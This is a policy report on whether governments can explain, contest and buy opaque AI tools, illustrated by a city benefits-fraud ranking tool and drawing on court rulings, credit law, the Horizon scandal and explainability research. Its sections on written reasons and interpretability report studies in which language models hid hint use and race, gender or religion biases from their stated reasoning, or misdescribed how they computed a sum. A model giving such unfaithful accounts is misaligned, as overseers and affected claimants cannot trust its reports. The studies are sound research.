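The court set conditions for future cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains COMPAS scores must warn that the developer has kept the method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about how it treats minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The warnings advise caution but don't specify how much to discount a score.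 In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

The Texas opinion cites *Loomis* in a footnote as a case about a "non-determinative factor". Houston had likewise argued that its score was just one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. The two courts therefore disagreed less about secrecy than about whether anyone could realistically have decided against the score.

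Under either approach, much depends on what the city's staff did after the tool ranked the applicant's claim. If an officer compared her declared rent with her lease, found a discrepancy and stopped the payments, the city has a reason of its own and is close to Wisconsin's position. If staff automatically suspend the top twenty claims each week, the city is in Houston's position. Even in the first case, the applicant needs to be able to check the inputs. Loomis had filled in the questionnaire himself, but commercial fraud tools can make inputs hard to check. Fergusson reports that Thomson Reuters trains and runs its Fraud Detect product partly on data from location services, credit agencies and social media.

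### European rights to an explanation

Dutch judges faced a similar problem in cases about nitrogen pollution. AERIUS is government software that calculates how much nitrogen a project, such as a larger cattle shed, will deposit on protected nature reserves. Officials relied on it to grant permits, and environmental groups challenged the results. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, warned that such software can become a black box to the people affected by a decision and leave them at a disadvantage in court. The court therefore required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without being asked. The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations in 2018.

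This goes further than *Loomis*, because the government must also disclose the design. The requirement suits AERIUS, which performs calculations that people wrote down. It would also cover parts of a ranking tool built on a frontier model: the reseller's instructions, the definition of risk and the fields taken from each claim. But many of the assumptions are in the model's weights, where nobody can read them, and the city does not have the training data. A Dutch city that took the ruling literally might be unable to rely on such a tool lawfully.

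Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts when a company or public body can base a decision solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a law, a contract or the person's explicit consent permits such a decision, the person must have safeguards, which normally include human review and a chance to contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

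Almost any buyer can put an employee between the score and the decision, but a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice limits how far this avoids the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A German woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA answered in general terms and withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

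This ruling can make a vendor answerable, but not necessarily in the benefits example. SCHUFA ran its own database and determined how to use it. A reseller that only processes claims on the city's instructions is in a different legal position, and the city would probably still owe the explanation. The applicant would also have to show that the ranking affected her significantly, which is easier if the city routinely stops payments on high-ranked claims than if it only sets them aside for review.

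In February 2025 the same court explained what counts as meaningful information. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically rated her creditworthiness. The court said she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested telling her how much a change in her data would have altered the result.

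That suggestion is useful for opaque systems because nobody has to examine the model's inner workings to follow it. The city could change the applicant's declared rent, run the ranking again and report that her claim fell from fourteenth to ninetieth. That report would be true and perhaps helpful, particularly if the declared rent was wrong. But it would not explain why rent mattered so much, and it could mislead her if her rank also changed when the city altered something irrelevant, such as the order of the documents.

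A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The ruling bars national laws that exempt such information from disclosure as a general rule. A judge could therefore read the reseller's instructions in private, though this would not help with the parts of the model that nobody can explain.

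Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right against the deployer. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision when they suffer a significant adverse decision based on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that are not fully automated. It does not require an account of the model's inner workings, so a city could comply by stating that the tool selected the claim and an officer then reviewed it, and by reporting what the officer found. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Because it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, claimants may struggle to use it before December 2027.

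Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which could matter to a disabled claimant. British courts may consider the two European rulings but need not follow them.

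### What American lenders must tell rejected applicants

American credit law has required reasons for much longer, and its rules are more exact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle most rejected applicants to a statement of the specific principal reasons for the rejection. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

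The official commentary on Regulation B describes how to find the reasons when a scoring system made the decision. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose this group averages 30 points for length of employment and 25 for existing debt. An applicant who scored 10 and 22 lost 20 points on employment and only 3 on debt, so the lender would report employment first. The lender must report the factors it actually scored, and cannot leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

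This method assumes that the score is a sum of separate parts. In a complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income, age of accounts and hundreds of other variables, so there may be no unique way to divide the score among them. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their models were complicated or opaque. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders could not pick the closest item from a sample form if the real reason was something else.

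The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a broad retreat from regulating by guidance. Lenders and applicants can rely more safely on the Act and Regulation B, which remain binding even if a circular is withdrawn and contain no exception for complex models. In practice, a lender that cannot identify its reasons has to change the model or stop using it for credit decisions. No such general rule covers the city's tool, although losing a housing benefit may harm a person at least as much as being refused a credit card.

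### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Reasons are of little use to someone who cannot challenge the evidence behind them. English criminal law makes such a challenge harder by presuming that a computer was working correctly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if the defendant can show that the software may not have been working properly, the burden shifts to the party relying on the evidence to prove that it was.

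Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the prosecution to show that the computer behind its evidence was operating properly, as Green (2023) recounts in *Computer says guilty*. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the presumption that computers work properly replaced it in 2000. Over the following years, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office had bought from what is now Fujitsu. Horizon showed money missing from their branches, but in many cases software faults had produced false shortfalls.

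A sub-postmaster needed evidence of those faults to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that Horizon might be to blame for a shortfall of about £74,000. Her defence had asked for more data about the system than the Post Office provided. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise.

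The presumption was only partly responsible. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew, and many of the sub-postmasters had pleaded guilty. Restoring section 69 might also help less than its supporters hope. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working, without requiring a computer expert. If a Post Office manager could have met the burden just as easily, Misra would have gained very little. Placing the burden on the prosecution protects the accused only if courts demand evidence such as error logs and test results.

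The Ministry's call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, proposed to reform the rules for evidence that software generates, including AI, and to leave out material that a device only records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. Its examples of what reform should cover included "automated fraud or plagiarism detection software", which describes the city's tool quite well. The Ministry was worried about reviving section 69 as it stood, because almost every prosecution now involves digital material and the old wording could cover all of it.

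Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, then tried to change the law by amending a bill on victims and courts. One version of her amendment would have reinstated section 69 (UK Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*). In February, the aim was to make prosecutors offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). When a redrafted amendment was debated in March, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to act through court rules rather than legislation, according to Westminster Brief. He also cited a letter from her reporting that France, Germany and India all require some proof that digital evidence is reliable, and noted that their criminal courts were still functioning. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law in May.

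The court rules have changed little so far. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) listed an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer. It aimed to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions", a much more modest goal than removing the presumption. The committee's June amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay. More than a year after the call for evidence closed, the presumption was still in place.

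Proposed Rule 707 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025) would let US federal courts admit certain machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony. In May 2026 the committee put the proposal back for further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

The English presumption fits AI especially badly. Horizon was supposed to add up correctly, so a wrong balance meant that something had broken. A tool that ranks claims by risk will put some honest claimants near the top even when it works as its makers intended. A court that presumed the city's tool was "operating correctly" would learn nothing from that about whether the applicant had done anything wrong. The applicant would also have to make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, a difficulty that Baroness Kidron raised in the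 March debate, as Parallel Parliament records.

### When software evaluates the bids

The company that lost the contract for the benefits tool also wants reasons, and the city would find it harder to give them if it had used AI to score the bids. US federal agencies are moving towards using AI this way. Jessica Tillipman argues in *Abdicated Judgment* (2026) that an agency that relies on an opaque tool may be unable to defend its award in court.

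Tillipman's argument rests on existing law. A rejected bidder can ask the Court of Federal Claims to review an award, and the agency must then show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a test from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision. Federal purchasing rules also require the official who selects the winner to exercise independent judgment and record the reasons for any trade-offs, such as paying more for a better design. She imagines an official on a tight deadline who receives a fifty-page evaluation from an AI assistant, sees no obvious errors and adopts it. The file contains ratings and tables, but nobody in the agency can say why one bidder's strengths were worth the higher price.

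Tillipman accepts that courts let officials rely on evaluation teams without reconstructing every step of their thinking, and an agency might argue that the same should apply to an AI tool. But an official can question a human evaluator and ask her to clarify or reconsider a judgment. The agency may have neither the contractual right nor the expertise to find out how a proprietary tool assessed a proposal. Its lawyers might then construct the reasons after the bidder sues.

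Tillipman would allow the tools but require them to produce readable rationales that follow the published criteria and link each conclusion to the text of a proposal. Evaluators would have to be able to revise or reject these rationales. An opaque model can easily produce them. They would help because an official can check each one against the bid and then adopt it as her own judgment or strike it out. The official should not assume that a rationale describes how the model reached its rating.

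Courts may soon have to rule on this. Smalley's *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* describes a lawsuit in which the losing bidder for a $450 million Army contract alleges that the award rested on "a classic AI hallucination". The allegation remains unproven, and Smalley works for a company that sells AI to the defence sector.

### Reasons that an opaque tool can support

Even if the tool is opaque, the city could tell the applicant a good deal. It could list the information about her that went into the ranking, so that she could correct a wrong address or an old income figure. It could state its own rules, including what it uses the tool to find, how many claims staff check each week and which regulation allows them to suspend payments. It could report how often claims with a similar rank turn out to be wrong. An officer could also explain which findings in the file justified stopping the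 payments, and why.

The city could not truthfully say why the model ranked this claim fourteenth rather than fortieth. It could repeat the ranking with different inputs and report what changed, but that would describe the model's behaviour without justifying it. The city also could not assure the claimant that her disability did not affect her rank merely because the tool had no field for it, since a model can infer disability from other details, such as the type of housing. It could not treat the rank as evidence that she had done something wrong, either. If seven in ten claims at her rank are honest, the rank is a reason to look at her lease, but the city still needs to find evidence of wrongdoing there.

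A benefit decision must also have a basis in law, which is separate from how a model works. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a language model to turn the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, into formal logic. A separate program then checked whether the agency's stated explanation was consistent with those rules and the facts of the case, and identified the provision at fault if it was not. They applied this system to material from 50 appeals and found that explanations could break the rules even when they looked reasonable to a human reader. A failed check means that the explanation does not justify the decision, though the decision itself may still be right.

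Such a check needs no access to the model that selected the claim. It would reject a letter saying that the city had stopped the applicant's housing benefit because of her risk score, unless a regulation made a risk score a ground for stopping it. A letter could pass if it said that her lease showed a lower rent than her claim and cited the rule on overpayments. She could answer that letter by producing a newer lease.

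## What a bidder can show about a model it cannot explain

The city would have more to tell the applicant if it had asked the bidders for evidence before choosing one. A bidder that cannot explain its model can still offer software that breaks a score into parts, model-written reasons for the score, and documents from the developer. A buyer should ask for all of these, but none of them reliably shows why the model ranked a particular claim where it did.

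### Dividing a score among the facts of a claim

Feature attribution is one of the most common ways to explain a model's output. It divides the output among the inputs, so a report on the benefits tool might show that the applicant's rent added 20 points to her risk score and her recent change of address added 10. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, calculate such figures differently.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing winnings among players who earned them together. It starts from a reference claim, replaces its details with the applicant's one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. Because the order of replacement can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over every possible order.

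Suppose the reference claim has a rent of £600 a month, no recent move and a score of 40. The applicant pays £800, has just moved and scores 70. Changing only the rent in the reference claim to £800 would raise its score to 50, while adding only the recent move would leave it at 40. If SHAP replaces the rent first, the rent gets 10 points and the move gets 20. If it replaces the move first, the move gets nothing and the rent gets 30. SHAP averages the two orders, so the rent gets 20 points and the move 10, which add up to the 30-point difference.

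Another vendor might choose a reference claim with a rent of £1,000. Suppose that claim scores 60, but would score 50 if only its rent were changed to the applicant's, or 100 if only her move were added. The same calculation then gives rent the opposite sign.

| Reference claim | Its score | Points for the applicant's rent | Points for her move |
|---|---|---|---|
| £600 rent, no recent move | 40 | +20 | +10 |
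| £1,000 rent, no recent move | 60 | −20 | +30 |

Both rows describe the same tool and the same applicant. Her rent raises her score compared with cheaper homes and lowers it compared with more expensive ones.

LIME makes many altered copies of her claim, runs the tool on them, and fits a straight-line formula to the scores, giving the closest copies the most weight. In this example a higher rent always raises the score, so LIME would count rent against her. A city using LIME might list her rent as a reason for the check, while a city using SHAP with the £1,000 reference would list it as a point in her favour.

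Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including the reference and how the software alters the inputs. They conclude that every method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report. A city could ask a bidder for the same information, starting with which reference claim it used and why.

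Conflicting explanations are common in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen explanations disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against. The paper also compares six methods on models trained for the study. With data from COMPAS, the sentencing tool in *Loomis*, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed even less on text. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. The benefits tool also processes text, and its underlying model is far larger.

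Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners two conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know. A bidder can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without breaking any professional standard. It might even engineer one, since Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which researchers produced almost any explanation they wanted while barely changing the model's predictions.

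The city can test the explanation software on a model whose behaviour it already knows. Sarpong and Commey describe a method in which researchers build a shortcut into a model, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the explanation software finds it. The city could have the reseller instruct a copy of the tool to favour claims from one postcode and run the software on that copy. If the software's explanation doesn't mention the postcode, the city has no reason to trust the same software about disability. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because software that detects a crude rule may miss a subtle one.

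### Reasons that the model writes itself

A language model can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A bidder may present this text as the tool's reasons, and it is much easier to read than a list of points. But the text helps the applicant only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

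*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) comes closer to the city's problem because it tests models on screening job applicants. Karvonen and Marks used real résumés and changed the names to signal race and gender. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. The bias returned when they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

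The models' written reasons did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either characteristic. The benefits tool also has to pick a few cases out of many, much like a hiring model that may accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks did not study disability, so their results do not show that the tool will be biased about it. But a city that looked for such bias by reading the tool's reasons could easily miss it.

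These experiments depend on researchers choosing what to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). One language model proposed factors that might affect a decision and wrote paired versions of applications, with and without each factor. The researchers then checked whether each factor changed the tested model's decisions and whether that model cited it as a reason. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

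In the loan test, adding one sentence about an applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one response and outweighed by a good credit record in the other, so an officer who read only one of them would have seen nothing wrong.

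Some of the results favor bidders. When Arcuschin and colleagues reported no hidden bias for a combination of model and factor, it was usually because the model had openly cited the factor. About a third of the hidden biases they reported have confidence intervals that include zero, so some of these may be noise.

Another test gave much better results for some models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river lies south of a place and whether that place lies south of the river. Some models argued plausibly for "no" both times by switching facts or standards. The paper counted a pair as unfaithful only if the contradiction was consistent over repeated answers and matched a general lean towards yes or no. GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs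 by this measure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was unfaithful on 0.04%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did almost perfectly on this test, although it had left out three hints in four in Anthropic's. Both results can be right, because this test detects contradictions and Anthropic's detects omissions. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. A bidder that quotes a high faithfulness score should be able to show that it measured faithfulness on benefit claims. It can't safely skip this measurement by using a newer model, since some newer models in the 2025 comparison were less faithful than the ones they replaced.

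*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the use of hints altogether. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a planted hint, and that a model may name a hint that had no influence on it. The supporting experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the objection is fair because an omission does not make the rest of the reasoning false. It still wouldn't help the applicant much, since accurate reasons can leave out the one factor she asked about.

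The city should ask for the written reasons anyway and treat them as leads. If the tool reports that a tenant's lease and claim show different rents, an officer can compare the two documents. But the officer learns almost nothing about whether disability mattered if the tool doesn't list it.

### Looking inside the model

A more ambitious bidder may offer interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a model's input and its answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, but the trace showed that this explanation was wrong.

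The method had severe limits. Anthropic's researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. Even a successful trace captured only part of the computation. A benefit claim with a lease and bank statements runs to thousands of words, and the city handles many such claims.

Interpretability can be more useful for answering a narrow question. Karvonen and Marks used it to reduce the bias they had found. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for text about one group, did the same for another, and took the difference as a direction, *u*, that roughly encodes race or gender. They then corrected each new list, *v*, as the model ran:

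*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* measures how far the list points towards one group, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. In four models with downloadable weights, it typically cut the bias to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

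A bidder could use this kind of edit to reduce a known influence even if it cannot explain any single decision. But the edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so if the bidder is a reseller renting a closed model, only the developer could make it. The researchers knew the edit had worked because they compared interview rates before and after, so a buyer would still need tests of the tool's outputs.

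Leading AI developers have said openly that they don't fully understand their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a conference in Geneva in May 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability." A bidder reselling a model can hardly claim to understand it better than the company that trained it.

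In late 2026 a buyer can reasonably ask whether the developer has looked for internal signals of disability or ethnicity, and how the outputs changed when it suppressed them. If a bidder claims to trace whole rankings, the city should ask what share of rankings the method accounts for when tested on claims of realistic length. Anthropic may meet its 2027 goal of detecting problems in models, but explaining why a model ranked one tenant fourteenth is harder.

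### System cards and the federal request list

The developer's system card is usually the most detailed document a reseller can pass on. It is good evidence of what the developer tested and which uses the developer had in mind. It is most credible where the developer admits a weakness, since the developer has no commercial reason to invent one.

Good scores on a model card are less informative for the city. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until they were given details about a particular employer, and a reseller adds the same kind of detail when it writes instructions for housing claims. The city should check that the card covers the version of the model used in the tool, and ask the reseller which tests it repeated after adding its instructions.

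US federal agencies must now request documents of this kind. OMB memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. An agency that buys a large language model "must obtain sufficient information from the vendor" to determine whether the model follows two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

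These principles differ from discrimination law. A benefits tool could get every fact right, show no political leaning and still rank disabled tenants too high. The memorandum's example of a bias test, giving the model pairs of prompts on political topics, would not reveal this problem. OMB lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. But an agency that wants error rates for disabled people would have to ask for them separately.

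At a minimum, the agency must request:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A bidder could meet most of this list by forwarding documents the developer has already published. The developer's acceptable use policy deserves more attention than it may get, because it could prohibit the agency's intended use.

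Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency may also make enhanced requests. These cover training that affects accuracy, the model's standing instructions, content filters, attempts to provoke biased answers, and the results and methods of bias tests. The agency can ask which controls it will have over the model, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. If the vendor is not the developer, the agency can ask what the vendor itself added, including instructions, filters and further training. For the benefits tool, this last request would be the most useful on either list, since the reseller wrote its own instructions and cannot claim to have no access to them.

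OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. In most purchases agencies lose little by this, because the weights alone would not explain a ranking. But without the weights, an independent expert cannot try an internal edit like the one in the hiring study.

The memorandum acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate, but gives the agency no power over a developer that refuses. However, agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In effect, the reseller bears the risk that the developer won't cooperate. A careful reseller would get the developer's promise to cooperate before bidding.

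The rules cover new federal solicitations from 11 December 2025 and, where practicable, existing contracts. The General Services Administration is to provide sample terms. The rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them, and they do not bind cities.

### What vendors wrote when governments asked

A coalition of American state and local governments has its own request list, a 23-question FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a published scale for transparency in public-sector AI.

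Vendors were best at describing their products' intended uses and limits, for which 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them, and another cited data "collected with proprietary methods". Ten more named the type of data but rarely said where it came from or whom it covered.

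None of the 39 got full marks for performance. Twenty-one gave no results, some gave a single figure from unnamed internal data, and none reported results on a public dataset that a buyer could use to compare products. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Such a number can mean very little without details. For example, if one benefit claim in twenty is fraudulent, a tool that clears every claim is 95% accurate but detects no fraud. Another vendor answered the performance question with the time its product saved on writing reports.

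The interviews suggest why the forms contained so little detail. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated them as advertising. Public officials wanted to use the forms to judge quality, but the coalition mainly checked that they were complete rather than accurate. Answers were also short because vendors feared public-records requests or lacked access to the underlying model. One vendor said it would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge".

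Confidentiality and lack of knowledge are better excuses for some omissions than for others. A vendor's instructions to its model may be valuable to a competitor, and a reseller may not know what the developer trained the model on. But an error rate reveals very little about how a product works, and a reseller can measure one without the developer's help. If a bidder refuses to give error rates, it most likely has not measured them or considers them unfavorable.

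The study covers only vendors and agencies that had dealings with the coalition, so vendors in general may disclose even less. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment of how much detail is enough. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation. For instance, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who carries out the reviews, what the reviewers look for and how often they overturn the result.

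### What cities manage to obtain

A buyer has to be able to ask a bidder for evidence that its model works. *Legacy Procurement Practices* draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities had no capacity to build AI themselves. In one city's tenders, each evaluator scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. A bidder could do well on those criteria without showing that its model's predictions were right.

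According to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, some city employees asked vendors to break down their accuracy figures by demographic group, but the vendors refused, often citing intellectual property. Other vendors supplied figures that the city could not use. A privacy specialist said that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how well a model fits its data, but did not know what counted as a good one.

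One official, whom the researchers call Rebecca, refused to buy a product when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She could refuse because her city required an AI review before any such purchase, and its policy already treated that answer as unacceptable. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. The benefits buyer would therefore do well to decide in advance who can reject a bid and which answers are unacceptable.

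Disclosing a system's weaknesses can also help a vendor make a successful sale, because the buyer can plan around them. One company admitted where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of those places.

A list of questions helps only if the city asks them. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) explain in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that Palantir's gift to New Orleans escaped the usual checks, and that key officials and council members did not know about it. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, sometimes without telling its staff. Johnson and colleagues therefore argue that most guidance on buying AI does not apply to most of the AI that cities acquire, because it assumes a formal tender. Some cities now send every software acquisition through a central review. The benefits buyer should send updates through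 one too, because much of a reseller's earlier evidence is out of date once it replaces the underlying model.

### What to make of the bidders' documents

In the benefits example, the city should ask each bidder for a test report that gives the number of claims tested, where they came from, how the bidder decided which were fraudulent, and the errors for disabled tenants and for other tenants. It should also ask for the date and the exact version of the model. European sellers will have to supply some of this from December 2027. The city can then check the most important figures with its own tests.

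| Bidder's claim | Document offered | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can show what drove each ranking" | SHAP or LIME report | How the score varies under the stated assumptions | Whether another reference or method would reverse the reasons |
| "The tool gives its reasons" | The model's written reasoning | Points that an officer can check against the file | Whether disability or another unmentioned factor affected the rank |
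| "Experts have looked inside the model" | Interpretability research | That the developer looked for particular signals in one version | Most of the computation behind any one ranking |
| "The underlying model is fair" | System card | The developer's own test results and admitted weaknesses | How the model treats housing claims under the reseller's instructions |
| "The developer allows this use" | Acceptable use policy | Whether the developer permits benefit screening | Whether the model is any good at it |
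| "The tool is 90% accurate" | Completed FactSheet | That the vendor has made a specific claim in writing | Which claims it tested, and who bears the errors |
| "We tested for bias against disabled tenants" | Full test report with error counts for each group | Error rates on the claims tested, if the report is honest | Whether this city's claims are similar, and whether the model has changed since |

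## Deciding whether to disqualify an unexplainable bid

Suppose a bidder for the benefits contract offers the lowest price, provides full error counts and admits that nobody can explain an individual ranking. Some officials will want to reject the bid for that admission alone. In a few countries, the law forbids certain uses of such a tool. Elsewhere, the city has to decide, within the limits procurement law sets on what a buyer can demand.

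### Laws that already restrict unexplained systems

France has the firmest rule. In 2018 its parliament gave public bodies more freedom to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged the law. They feared that self-learning algorithms would revise their own rules until officials no longer knew the basis of their decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision, and describe the algorithm's main features if she asks. She must be able to appeal to officials, who may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. No authority may decide by algorithm alone if the processing involves sensitive data, including health data.

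The ruling deals separately with secret and technically opaque systems. If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing certain protected secrets, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. Those secrets include how offences are detected, so a French city that kept its fraud tool confidential to stop people from gaming it would have to leave the decisions to staff. Opaque systems conflict with a duty that *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) added to the bill, which requires the authority to be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval can never be the sole basis of a decision.

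A frontier model doesn't normally revise itself between releases, so the city's tool might not fall under that last prohibition. It would still fail the duty to explain, and details of a claimant's disability would probably count as health data. A French city therefore could not let the tool stop payments by itself. The bar does not apply if an officer makes a real decision, but the city would still have to disclose its use of the tool. According to a note on an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the duty to disclose also covers decisions based partly on an algorithm.

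Italy requires more disclosure, but in a much smaller area: technology that public buyers acquire to automate their own purchasing. Article 30 of the 2023 procurement code, reprinted in *Newsletter n. 7/2023* (2023) from ANAC, the country's anti-corruption authority, requires these buyers to secure the source code, the documentation and anything else that helps them understand how the technology works. They must also include tender clauses requiring the supplier to correct errors and unwanted effects. Companies affected by an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic, and a human must be able to confirm or overturn the decision.

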